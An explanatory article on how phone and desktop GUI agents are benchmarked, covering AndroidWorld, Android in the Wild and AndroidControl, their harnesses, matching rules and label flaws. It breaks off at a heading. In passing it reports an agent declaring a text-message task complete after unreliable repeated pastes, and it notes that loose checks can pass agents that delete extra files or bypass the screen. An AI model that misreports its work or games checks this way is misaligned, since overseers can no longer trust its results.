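# Mobile and desktop GUI agents: what low-level control benchmarks measure and what they leave out

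## How a GUI agent works and how it is tested

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a device's screen and operating its graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields that people use. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "text Jane that I'll be there", and the agent taps, types and scrolls until it judges the task complete. The approach appeals to developers because nearly every app has a screen, but apps often lack a programming interface for the function a user wants. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes this lack, and also suggests that such agents could help people who cannot use their hands because of a disability or because they are driving or cooking.

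Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks concentrate on low-level actions, such as a single tap, swipe, scroll, key press or text entry, rather than commands like "send this message". Many published scores come from large models on remote servers, so it is unclear how well they apply to an agent that has to run on a phone.

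### One text message, step by step

GUI agents share a simple loop. Software captures the current screen, a model picks an action, software carries the action out, and the changed screen becomes the input for the next round. One such round is a step, and the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is an episode. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail on desktop and web tasks, gives the model's part of a step as a formula:

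aₜ ~ π(· | I, hₜ, oₜ, Rₜ)

At each step t, a policy π, here a language model, outputs an action aₜ. Its input is the instruction I, the current screenshot oₜ, a short history hₜ of recent screenshots and actions, and any earlier steps Rₜ that the software has fetched from a memory store.

Sending a text message shows the loop at work. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, built 116 tasks for a simulated Android phone, and one of them is to send a given message to a given number in the app Simple SMS Messenger within 12 steps. Droidrun's *Simple Sms Send Clipboard Content*, a log from a developer of phone agents, records an attempt at a close variant in which the message text is already on the clipboard. The necessary actions are these:

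1. Open Simple SMS Messenger.
2. Tap the "+" button to start a new conversation.
3. Type the phone number into the field "Add Contact or Number…".
4. Tap the checkmark to confirm the recipient.
5. Paste the text into the field "Type a message…" (in the plain version of the task, type it).
6. Tap the "SMS" button to send.

Droidrun's agent took nine actions because it got stuck on the fifth item. It pasted, pasted again, long-pressed the field and pasted once more, although the log marks each attempt as a success. Then it tapped "SMS" and declared the goal complete. An agent's own report is weak evidence that it did the job. If two of the pastes had worked, the recipient would have received the text twice, and the agent could still have given the same report.

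### Screenshots, accessibility trees and grounding

To start the conversation, Droidrun's agent chose "element 12" from a list instead of giving a position on the screen. The list came from the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system provides for tools such as screen readers. In AndroidWorld, each entry holds the element's text, a description, the box it occupies on the screen, and markers for whether a user can click or scroll it. An agent can observe the screen through the accessibility tree, a screenshot, or both. AndroidWorld's screenshots are 2400 by 1080 pixels.

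A tree gives the model exact positions in plain text, but its quality depends on the app's developers. *Android in the Wild*, by Rawles and colleagues, reports that this metadata is often poor or missing because most users never interact with it. The Android tree described in that paper also leaves out the contents of embedded web pages and of canvases, which are areas that an app paints directly. A screenshot shows whatever the user would see, but the model has to work out which parts of the image are buttons.

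Early results did not settle whether agents do better with the tree alone or with a screenshot added. In the 2024 AndroidWorld tests, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo completed 30.6% of tasks from the tree alone and 25.4% when it also got a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn over the elements. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent did better with the screenshot, completing 22.8% of tasks compared with 19.4% from the tree alone. Newer agents often use the screenshot without the tree. For example, the phone agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026) receives the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running note of its progress, and returns one action.

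Grounding means turning an intention ("press Save") into the right place on the screen. With a tree, the model can do this by naming an entry, but with a bare screenshot it has to produce coordinates. Grounding can fail even when the plan is sound. Rawles and colleagues describe an AndroidWorld task in which the agent had to add a line at the top of an existing note. It tapped the text field as a whole, which put the cursor after the existing text, so the new line landed at the bottom, and the agent saved the note. Some tests measure grounding on its own. *Video2GUI* (2026), for example, reports it separately from task completion, using sets such as OSWorld-G, which has 564 samples from Linux screens.

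### Emulators, ADB and the harness

The phone in these tests is usually an emulator, software that imitates a phone on another computer. AndroidWorld imitates a Pixel 6 with Android 13, needs 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, and can run on a laptop. Researchers can also reset an emulator to a saved state. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts each task from the same saved snapshot of the phone, so that changes one agent makes do not affect the next. Desktop benchmarks use virtual machines, which similarly imitate a whole computer. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) lists Android emulators, virtual machines and web environments among the settings for full-task tests.

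A GUI agent controls an Android phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that sends commands to the device and reads its state. When the model chooses where to tap, the software around it issues an ADB command to tap at those coordinates. Similar commands type text and open apps. ADB can also read files, app databases and settings, so a benchmark can use it to check, for example, whether the agent actually sent a message. It works with physical phones too.

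A model by itself only turns text and images into text. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, executes its actions and manages its memory. *CUA-Lite* (2026), an open platform for computer-use agents, defines the harness as "the scaffolding that makes a model an agent".

That scaffolding can be elaborate. Droidrun's *Achieving 91.4% on Android World* describes a harness in which a manager model sets the next subgoal, an executor model takes a single action towards it, and the manager then revises the plan based on the result. After every action, the harness waits half a second and compares screens until they stop changing, so that the model doesn't act on a half-loaded page. It supplies the previous accessibility tree along with the current one, and it sends heavy text editing to a separate agent that can replace a field's contents at once.

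The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, ran eight models on 55 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld under 126 harness configurations. In one comparison they changed only the format in which the model states its actions. The first format has a separate function for each kind of action and takes coordinates in pixels. The second has a single tool for all actions and scales coordinates to a grid from 0 to 999. Switching from the first to the second lowered Kimi K3's average score from 87.66 to 32.72 out of 100 and raised Qwen3.8 Flash Next's from 28.90 to 81.64, reversing which model scored higher.

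Some of that gap comes from syntax errors that have little to do with using a computer. On one task, the Qwen model sent each coordinate as a one-item list where the function required a whole number. The harness rejected three attempts without returning an error message, and the episode scored zero without a single click. When the researchers let the harness return the error, the model recovered from the vast majority of such mistakes. The choice of harness also affects strong models. GPT-6 Astra was the steadiest of the eight, with an average score between 84 and 94 in the middle 80% of configurations, while Claude Fable 5's average ranged from 52 to 88. A published score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

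The emulated phone and the model can run on different machines. For example, the emulator can run on a laptop and the model in a data centre, with the harness sending each screen over the network and receiving an action back. On-device inference means running the model on the user's own phone or computer, within the limits of its memory and processor. A benchmark that uses Android can therefore test a model too large for any Android phone.

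Wherever the model runs, each step needs at least one call to it, because the result of an action appears only on the next screen. Some harnesses make fewer calls by accepting several actions in one response, as Zhao and colleagues did. M3A, the agent that accompanied AndroidWorld, makes two calls per action, one to choose the action and another to compare the screens before and after it and write a summary for its history. A text message that takes nine actions therefore needs eighteen calls.

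### Offline and online testing

An offline test uses recordings of people carrying out tasks on a phone, with every screen and action saved. The test shows the model one recorded screen at a time, together with the instruction and the actions so far, and compares the model's proposed action with the person's. This is called action matching. The test never executes the model's actions, so if the model picks the wrong button on the third screen, it still receives the recorded fourth screen, as if it had picked the right one.

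Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* that offline testing assumes static screens and a model that stays on the recorded path. The model also reads a history it didn't produce, which lacks its own earlier reasoning. They tried an intermediate version that puts the model's own outputs into the history whenever its action matched the recording. Across six models, single-step accuracy in this version tracked success on AndroidWorld more closely than the ordinary offline score did.

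The recordings are expensive to make, but an offline test is then easy to run because it needs no emulator and uses the same questions every time. Rawles and colleagues, who proposed action matching for *Android in the Wild*, acknowledged that it sacrifices some accuracy. An agent can lose a point for pressing the phone's back button where the person pressed the app's own, even though that is not a mistake. An offline test also cannot show whether an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently scored higher online than offline on Chinese phone apps, and attributes the difference to their ability to explore and recover on a live phone.

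Several groups have tried to accept more than one correct route or action while still scoring agents against recordings. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges several recorded routes through a task into one graph and passes an agent that reaches the end by any of them. It still fails an agent that takes a good route none of the annotators took. The desktop test in *OpenCUA* (2025) allows more than one correct action at a step, and its results correlate strongly with those of online tests. The paper argues that the two kinds of score should agree when the agent has few steps to spare, because it then has little chance to recover from errors. There is less reason to expect agreement when the step limit is generous.

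An online test lets the agent act on a live system and inspects the outcome. In a state check, the benchmark examines files, databases or settings after the attempt. For the text message, AndroidWorld looks in the phone's message database. Because the route does not matter, the agent can take a different path or correct itself. Rawles and colleagues therefore call online evaluation the gold standard in the AndroidWorld paper.

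Online testing also takes much more work. Each AndroidWorld task has its own code to set up the phone, check the result and clean up afterwards. *OpenCUA* describes online desktop tests as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce over time. The need for automatic checks also limits which apps can be tested. AndroidWorld uses only apps that need no login and can keep their data on the device. According to *PersonalAlign* (2026), many everyday apps will not run on emulators because of privacy and security restrictions, and on a real phone a person has to inspect each run. An online score is therefore a good measure of success on tasks that researchers could test automatically, which may not be the tasks people most want done.

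Checking only the end state also loses information. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that a final-success score shows whether an agent finished the task but not how reliably it got there. A text message sent in six clean actions scores the same as one sent after three unnecessary attempts at pasting, as long as the right message went out.

The table lists the main benchmarks for phones and desktops. AndroidControl and Android in the Wild are collections of recorded demonstrations. Windows Agent Arena adapts OSWorld to Windows. *MobileWorld* (2025) includes both tasks that use only the interface and tasks in which the agent must ask the user questions or call outside tools. KnowU-Bench adds requests that depend on the user's habits. Fixed rules can't fully score these requests, so a language model judges part of the result. The task counts for the recorded collections and the desktop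 benchmarks come from a comparison in the AndroidWorld paper by Rawles and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Year | Platform | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 2023 | Android (recordings) | 30,378 instructions | Action matching |
| AndroidControl | 2024 | Android (recordings) | 15,283 | Action matching |
| AndroidWorld | 2024 | Android emulator | 116 templates | State check |
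| OSWorld | 2024 | Desktop | 369 | State check |
| Windows Agent Arena | 2024 | Windows desktop | 154 | State check |
| MobileWorld | 2025 | Android | 116 interface-only, plus others | Rule-based checks |
| KnowU-Bench | 2026 | Android emulator | 192 | Rule-based checks and a language-model judge |

The task counts are not comparable from row to row. AndroidWorld's 116 tasks are templates, and a random seed sets details such as names and dates, so one template can yield any number of different tasks. Android in the Wild has far more instructions, but about 87% of its 715,142 recorded episodes demonstrate just 306 of them, all for Google's own apps.

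## Comparing an agent with recorded taps and swipes: Android in the Wild and AndroidControl

Android in the Wild, released in 2023, contains 715,142 demonstrations, while the largest comparable earlier set of phone recordings held about 4,700. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, still lists it as the largest public dataset for phones. The agents first tested on it are long out of date, but their scores show how action matching works and where it goes wrong. AndroidControl came out a year later with a better matching rule, but it has other problems.

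### How people recorded the episodes

Rawles and colleagues collected the data in two stages. In the first, paid raters used a mouse and keyboard to operate an emulated phone on a desktop computer. The software gave each rater a randomly chosen instruction, such as "show my schedule for next week in Google Calendar", and started the phone on a random screen, so the rater had to navigate to the right app. The researchers wrote some of the instructions, took others from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones, and generated the rest with a language model. Each episode ended when the rater marked the task as complete or impossible. Some tasks, such as turning on the flashlight, are impossible on an emulator.

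In the second stage, raters added short tasks to finished episodes, because they can demonstrate an instruction such as "go to next week" only when a calendar is already open in its week view. They picked out stretches of two to five frames and described what each stretch achieved. They had to avoid words such as "click" and "tap", so they wrote "disable airplane mode" instead of "tap airplane mode". The paper calls the results single-step tasks, although one of them can span several screens.

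| Group | Episodes | Distinct instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Google apps | 625,542 | 306 |
| Installing apps and logging in | 25,760 | 688 |
| Web shopping | 28,061 | 13,473 |
| General | 9,476 | 545 |
| Single-step | 26,303 | 15,366 |

In Android in the Wild, each Google-app instruction has about 2,000 demonstrations on average, and each web-shopping instruction has two. To keep the Google apps from dominating the results, Rawles and colleagues scored each group separately and averaged the scores. The recordings come from eight types of device and four versions of Android. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, counted only the episodes that involve Android apps and found 505,000, with about 1,600 distinct instructions.

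### Touch points and listed elements

An action in Android in the Wild has four fields: a type, a touch point where the finger lands, a lift point where it leaves the screen, and any typed text. The seven types are gesture, text entry, back, home, enter, task complete and task impossible. Taps and swipes are both gestures. A gesture counts as a tap if its two points are within 0.04 of each other, and as a scroll otherwise. Two points are enough to record a drag along a slider or a sideways swipe through a row of pictures, and an agent that outputs two points can act anywhere on the screen.

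Other agents choose from a list of screen elements. Rawles and colleagues tested one built on Google's language model PaLM 2, which did not see the screenshot. Software detected the text and icons in the image and numbered them, and the model tapped an element by giving its number. The people in the recordings could tap anywhere, and they sometimes tapped places where the software had not detected an element. In 33% of the episodes in the standard test, at least one recorded tap belonged to no listed element, so the agent could not match the whole episode. It matched 39.6% of steps overall and 58% of the steps it could express. Part of its shortfall therefore came from the action format, but it is hard to say how much, because taps on clearly detected buttons may also be easier to predict.

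Li and colleagues, who built AndroidControl, found that language models did equally well whether they identified an element by its number or by the coordinates of its centre. They chose coordinates because these also allow taps outside the listed elements. But they had already discarded every recorded tap that fell outside the listed elements, so their scores leave out the taps for which this choice matters most.

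### What counts as a match

Under the Android in the Wild rule, two actions can match only if they have the same type. Two taps match if they are at most 14% of the screen apart, or if both fall inside the same detected bounding box after the software enlarges it to 240% of its size. Two scrolls match if both are mainly vertical or both are mainly horizontal.

The 14% tolerance for taps is generous. On a screen 2,400 pixels tall, 14% of the height is 336 pixels. Li and colleagues print an example of a phone's settings in which the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switches are 226 pixels apart. If the 14% applies to the height, an agent that turned off Bluetooth where the person had turned off Wi-Fi would get full credit for the tap. The scroll rule, as the paper states it, does not compare direction, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

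Each episode then gets two scores:

partial score = matching actions ÷ actions in the episode

complete score = 1 if the partial score is 1, otherwise 0

The best agent in the 2023 paper had a partial score of about 73%, and episodes average 6.5 steps. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.73, the agent would match every step of a seven-step task about 11% of the time (0.73⁷).

Real steps are not independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. Rawles and colleagues noticed that their agent made more mistakes in later steps. Suppose the chance of a correct action falls over the seven steps, say 95, 92, 85, 75, 65, 55 and 44%. The average is still 73%, but the product is only 9%. One plausible reason for such a decline is that episodes start alike. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, pooled several such datasets to train agents and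 found that many recordings begin with similar actions and similar screens, such as the phone's home screen. The agent's own earlier mistakes cannot be the cause, because an offline test always shows it the correct recorded screen.

When errors are concentrated in certain episodes, the partial and complete scores are closer together. If an agent did 73% of episodes perfectly and got every step wrong in the rest, both scores would be 73%.

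Li and colleagues measured how step accuracy relates to whole-task success on AndroidControl. Their fine-tuned model was right on 64–71% of steps in tasks of five and six steps. It got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step tasks. Multiplying the step accuracies would give 11–18% and 7–13%, which is only a rough guide to the size of the drop. Their untuned PaLM 2 model never completed a task longer than five steps. *UItron* reports a related effect on Chinese apps, where models differed much more in whole-task success than in step accuracy.

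### What the 2023 agents scored

Rawles and colleagues trained one agent from scratch by behavioural cloning, teaching it to reproduce the action a person took, given the instruction and the screen. One version also saw the two previous steps. They compared it with two PaLM 2 agents that were not trained on the dataset. One received only the instruction and the screen. The other also received five worked examples and its action history, and wrote out its reasoning before acting.

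The standard test splits the episodes at random, so most test instructions also occur in the training data. Four harder tests hold something back:

- **Android version:** the agent trains on versions 10 to 12 and is tested on 13.
- **Subject:** the researchers blank out the things an instruction mentions, leaving a pattern such as "add … to the cart on …", and keep all instructions with the same pattern on one side of the split.
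- **Verb:** they blank out the verb instead, so that "open the shopping cart" and "view the shopping cart" stay together.
- **Domain:** the test uses apps and websites that are absent from training.

The table gives partial scores in per cent.

| Agent | Standard | Version | Subject | Verb | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.7 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Behavioural cloning with history | 73.1 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 59.7 |
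| PaLM 2 | 30.9 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 25.3 |
| PaLM 2 with examples and history | 39.6 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 35.8 |

The PaLM 2 agents ran on only 288 episodes per test, so their scores have a margin of error of about six points either way, and most of the differences between their scores across tests mean little. The cloned agent's score really did drop, by about ten points on a new version of Android and by 13 on new apps and websites.

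The averages hide a large drop in the Google apps, where the cloned agent with history scored 75.7% on the standard test and 48.4% on new subject patterns. On web shopping, which has thousands of different instructions, it scored about the same on both tests (68.5% and 69.5%). In the Google apps, two thousand demonstrations of one instruction taught the agent to follow that instruction but little about how to follow similar ones.

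Rawles and colleagues also had people judge the cloned agent as it acted on a live emulator, using an average of 86.5 Google-app episodes for each test except the one with new domains. An episode passed only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. The human pass rate was higher than the automatic complete score because a task often has several valid paths and the recording contains only one, so the researchers concluded that the complete score is a lower bound on true success. The partial score tended to rise and fall with the human pass rate.

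That holds for what they measured, but the matching rule does not guarantee it. A tap on the wrong switch can still match, so an agent that made many near misses could score higher than it deserved. The human judges also failed any episode that contained a wrong action, whereas a state check would pass an agent that made a mistake and then corrected it.

### AndroidControl: more apps and fewer repeats

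Li and colleagues, also at Google, wanted variety. AndroidControl has 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 apps. Twenty annotators recorded it over a year on physical Pixel phones, which they controlled from a web page. The researchers gave them general descriptions of what an app can do, and the annotators chose an app and made up a task. For the last four months they also played 20 invented characters, each with a job, hobbies and weekend plans, so that the tasks would not all sound alike.

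In AndroidControl, annotators typed a short description of each action before taking it, such as "set the hours to 6". These descriptions serve as low-level instructions, while a high-level instruction states the goal of the whole episode. A test that gives the agent the low-level instructions mostly measures grounding. With only the high-level instruction, the agent must also work out what to do next.

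AndroidControl's matching rule is stricter than Android in the Wild's because a tap has to land inside the box of the element that the person tapped. The rule also treats the system's back command as equivalent to a tap on a "Back" button, and the command to open an app as equivalent to a tap on an element with the app's name. The main score is step accuracy, the share of steps that match.

Without training on the dataset, the best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, reached 42.1% on high-level instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, PaLM 2S, on increasing numbers of episodes. The table shows its step accuracy in per cent on test tasks like those in training and on apps absent from its training data.

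| Training episodes | High-level, familiar | High-level, unseen apps | Low-level, familiar | Low-level, unseen apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 76.3 |
| 13,604 (all) | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

After training on a hundred episodes, the model did about as well on unseen apps as on familiar ones. After training on ten thousand, it did 12 points worse on unseen apps than on familiar ones when following high-level instructions, so some of what it learned from the extra data was specific to the apps in that data. Its ability to follow low-level instructions carried over better, which makes sense because "press Save" means much the same in most apps.

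Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of episodes, and Li and colleagues extrapolated from this trend. To complete 95% of five-step tasks, a model needs about 99% accuracy on each step (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). They estimated that this would take 2 million episodes for familiar apps and 150 million for unfamiliar ones, and concluded that fine-tuning on more demonstrations alone may not be enough for new apps. The estimates are very rough because they extrapolate to about 150 and 11,000 times as many episodes as the researchers had, and the trend must flatten before accuracy reaches 100%. They also assume that an agent never recovers from a mistake, which Li and colleagues acknowledge makes the estimates pessimistic.

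The training method matters too. Qu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on HyperTrack, their own set of 16,080 recorded tasks from 674 Chinese apps, and also found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training data. But reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an action and earns a reward for matching the recorded one, beat plain imitation on the same recordings. The advantage was modest on familiar material and much larger on unseen apps. The figure of 150 million therefore applies to one 2023 model trained in one way.

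AndroidControl also exposed two weaknesses that a single average would hide. First, the fully trained model, given only the goal, detected that a task was finished just 38.6% of the time, and in 30.7% of cases it scrolled instead. On a live phone, such an agent can carry on past the goal and undo its own work. Second, the same model did worse outside Google's own apps. In a sample of 500 steps, with only the high-level instruction, it scored 82.5% on Google's apps and 58.7% on others. Li and colleagues link this gap to the quality of the screen descriptions, since the agent read the accessibility tree and not the screenshot.

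### AndroidControl-Curated and the tasks that every agent failed

By 2025 even very large models seemed stuck at around 60% on AndroidControl's harder tasks. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) blamed the benchmark in *AndroidControl-Curated*. They had noticed that training on more AndroidControl data sometimes made a model worse, and when they inspected the data, they judged about 30% of it to be flawed.

They first repaired the scoring of taps. Exact point matching, which they describe as the usual method, requires the agent to hit the recorded point with little or no tolerance. They instead accepted any point inside the box of the intended element. Li and colleagues had used boxes from the start, so the change in effect undoes a stricter rule that others had since applied to the same data.

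Leung and colleagues then examined the labels. They ran three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and collected the tasks that all three failed. A language model reviewed each failure and proposed a new instruction or answer where it found a defect, and human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals. Some defects are obvious. One task was to find literature art in the app Artsy, and the recorded answer was to swipe left even though the search results were already on the screen. Another was to look for a venison goulash recipe, and the recorded answer was to type the text, so tapping the search bar first counted as wrong.

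The table gives the success rates on the hard subset, in per cent, after each repair.

| Model | Original | With boxes | With boxes and corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Magma-R1 (3B) | 57.6 | 69.1 | 75.3 |

Magma-R1, the researchers' own model, has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and nearly equals a Qwen model with 235 billion. The researchers present this as a sign that agents small enough for a phone are closer to practical use than people had thought.

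Reviewing only the tasks that strong agents fail biases the result. The three agents used to select the tasks had scored zero on all of them, so corrections could raise their scores but never lower them. Wrong labels that an agent happened to match stayed in the benchmark and kept adding to agents' scores. Some rewrites also made tasks easier. One original instruction was to get inspiration from a named artist's work on the site DeviantArt, with no indication of where to look. The new instruction is to explore the "Daily Deviations" section, so the agent no longer has to work out where to go.

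However, this bias can have added at most the 3.1 to 6.2 points that came from correcting tasks. Most of the improvement came from the boxes, a fairer rule for taps, which added 6.9 to 11.5 points. Without the corrections, Qwen3-VL-235B still scores 71.7% and Magma-R1 69.1%. Measuring the label errors without this bias would require reviewing a random sample of all tasks, including those the agents passed.

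Leung and colleagues trained Magma-R1 on 2,400 samples selected from AndroidControl-Curated itself, so comparing its score with the Qwen model's is reliable only to the extent that those samples are separate from the test tasks.

The 76.5% success rate is probably a score per step, although the paper defines success as completing all the steps of a task and reaching the intended final screen. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right type of action 88.2% of the time. If steps were independent, it would get all five types right in only about 53% of five-step tasks, so a whole-task success rate of 76.5% would require its errors to be concentrated in a small minority of tasks. *Imagine to Act* computes success on the same benchmark over all annotated steps, and *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses "SR", the usual abbreviation for success rate, for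 an exact match on a single step of the original AndroidControl. If the 76.5% is per step and steps are independent, the model would match every step of a five-step task about 26% of the time, which is a long way from practical use.

The share of flawed tasks is also uncertain. Leung and colleagues put it at about 30% in their introduction, but later write that three kinds of defect affect over 70% of the samples: wrong answers (37.6%), unclear tasks (24.1%) and several valid actions (8.1%). Reading the second figure as a share of the tasks that all three agents failed could reconcile the two. If those tasks made up 30% of the benchmark, about 21% of all tasks would be flawed.

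That would agree with a separate audit, in which Yang and colleagues found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of AndroidControl. They corrected the labels, released the result as AndroidControl-v2, and tested models on it with 398 samples. Scores did not rise to 75%. With high-level instructions, their own best model reached 64.3%, and GPT-5 with a separate grounding model reached 61.3%. The two corrected versions contain different tasks, so comparing these scores doesn't show which version is more accurate. When cleaning their training data, Yang and colleagues also filtered by agreement, dropping any step where a Qwen model matched the recorded action in fewer than three of ten tries. This does little harm in training data, where the worst outcome is losing some hard but valid examples, but a test needs those examples to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

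### From matched steps to finished tasks

AndroidControl has several versions, and groups apply different rules to them. Qu and colleagues, for example, leave out the steps that open an app. They report 69.1% for the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B with high-level instructions, while Yang and colleagues report 45.2% for the same model on AndroidControl-v2. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and rules used. Researchers still use both the original and the curated version, often alongside a live test. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses AndroidControl to test the choice of single steps and AndroidWorld to see how errors build up over a whole episode. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) pairs AndroidControl-Curated with AndroidWorld in the same way.

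Yang and colleagues worked out when a step score can tell us anything about finished tasks. Their starting point is that a match and a miss carry different information. If the agent's action matches the recorded one, it is valid. If it doesn't match, it may be wrong, or it may be one of the other valid actions that nobody recorded. (This assumes a strict rule. Under the 14% rule, even a match can be wrong.) They then proved a lower limit on the chance J of completing a task:

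J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps, M is the offline match rate, and η is the share of steps on which the agent takes a valid action that differs from the recording. C measures how much the screens the agent reaches differ from the recorded ones. It equals 1 when they are alike and increases as they diverge. The proof assumes that every failed episode contains at least one invalid action and that every screen the agent reaches appears in the recordings. It does not require the steps to be independent.

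With seven steps, a match rate of 73%, no unrecorded valid actions and the best case of C = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7 × 0.27 = −0.89, which guarantees nothing. For the formula to guarantee even a 50% chance of success, matched and unrecorded valid actions together must make up about 93% of steps. The agent may do much better than its guarantee, but the match rate alone cannot show that.

Yang and colleagues saved copies of their models during training and found a correlation of 0.76 between the copies' offline scores and their success on AndroidWorld, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.89 for models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their starting point, and 0.63 for models trained without it. Without the penalty, models kept earning more reward during training for matching recorded actions while their results on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld got worse,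 so training directly for the match score made it a poorer guide to whether an agent could do the task.

Step scores can also be misleading about which design is better. Qu and colleagues found that several models matched more recorded actions when they did not write out their reasoning first. Yang and colleagues trained a 3B model with and without written reasoning. Without it, the model's score on AndroidControl-v2 with high-level instructions fell from 55.8% to 48.7%, but its success rate on AndroidWorld fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.2%. Reasoning seems to matter most when the agent has to deal with the results of its own actions.

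*Ferret-UI Lite* (2025) describes a 3B model designed to run on a user's own device. The model succeeds on 86.6% of AndroidControl's low-level tasks and 68.9% of its high-level ones. On AndroidWorld, where it has to carry out the whole task on a working emulator, it succeeds 28% of the time.

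## Checking what changed on the phone: AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld runs an agent on a phone emulator and scores the state the agent leaves the phone in. Google researchers released it in 2024, and it became the usual online test for phone agents. The best agent at launch completed 30.6% of its 116 tasks, and by 2026 several developers reported 100%. Much of that rise is real improvement, but some of it comes from repeated attempts, altered checks and training on the benchmark's own tasks.

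### How a task works

In the design by Rawles and colleagues, each task is a short program with five parts: a goal, a generator of random values, a set-up routine, a success check and a clean-up routine. For the task of sending a text message, they work like this:

1. The generator picks a phone number and a message at random, and the program inserts both into the instruction. A seed fixes the choice, so two researchers who use the same seed get the same number and message.
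2. The set-up routine empties the phone's SMS database.
3. The agent reads the instruction and acts until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps.
4. The check opens the SMS database and searches for a message with that text to that number.
5. The clean-up routine empties the database again.

Every task starts on the same emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13, with its clock set to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so an instruction such as "delete all events scheduled for this Thursday" refers to the same date in every run. The 20 apps stay at fixed versions. Some, such as the camera and settings, come with Android, and the rest are open-source. About half of the tasks involve four of them: a calendar, the Android settings, the note-taking app Markor and the recipe app Broccoli. None of the apps requires a login, so the benchmark leaves out shopping, banking and social apps that need an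 account.

The set-up routine often adds distractors. For example, before the agent has to delete a particular file, the routine creates that file and several others that should stay. The table shows what the checks inspect in four tasks.

| Task | What the check inspects |
|---|---|
| Send a given text to a given number | The SMS database, for a matching message |
| Create a drawing with a given name in the Pictures folder | The file system, for a file at that path |
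| Create a note and text its contents to a given number | Half a point for a file with the right text, half for a matching message |
| Set a timer without starting it | The elements on the screen, for the right time |

Most checks read stored data, which stays the same when an app's layout changes. A few tasks, like the timer task, leave no stored data that is convenient to inspect, so their checks read the screen.

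For the file deletion task, Rawles and colleagues print a condition that tests only whether the target file is gone. An agent that emptied the whole folder, including the distractors, would also meet that condition. Checks on app databases can be stricter, because the code can look for missing rows as well as new ones.

The launch scores evidently include half points, because a score of 30.6% on 116 tasks equals 35.5 points, which is not a whole number of tasks. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, re-ran many agents and counted only full passes. Counting half points makes little difference because few tasks have two parts.

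In another 25 tasks, the agent answers a question, such as which events the calendar shows on a certain date, and changes nothing on the phone. The check compares the agent's text reply with the expected answer. The set-up routine must not create a distractor that would change that answer, so the calendar task's definition forbids any other event on that date. The researchers drafted some of these definitions with a language model and corrected them by hand, since the drafts often had missing or invented fields.

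Six volunteers with programming skills worked through all the tasks before release and found more than 30 bugs, which the researchers fixed. Users have since found more problems. Lim and colleagues, for instance, left out four of the 116 tasks when they collected agents' mistakes because faults in the environment made those tasks unreliable.

### Actions, function calls and the step limit

The agent can tap, long-press, scroll in four directions, type, and press enter, home or back. It can also wait for a screen to load, submit an answer, or declare the task complete or impossible. Another action opens an app by name, which is a small shortcut because a person would have to find the icon first.

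AndroidWorld also has a few functions that directly send an SMS, open a web page or manage contacts. Rawles and colleagues included them for research on agents that mix function calls with taps. One such call could finish the text-message task, which otherwise takes six actions, and the check would pass it because the message would be in the database. An agent that changed the right files through shell commands would also pass. A score on AndroidWorld therefore measures skill with a screen only if the harness restricts the agent to the screen.

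Each task has its own step limit, about twice the number of steps human annotators needed. The limit is 12 for sending a text, 78 for merging three notes and 120 for saving a route with several waypoints in a map app. More than 40 tasks have a limit of 10, which suggests a person needs about five steps for each. The limit mainly stops agents that loop forever, but it also leaves room for mistakes. Droidrun's nine actions, three of them unnecessary, were within the limit of 12.

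### The first agents

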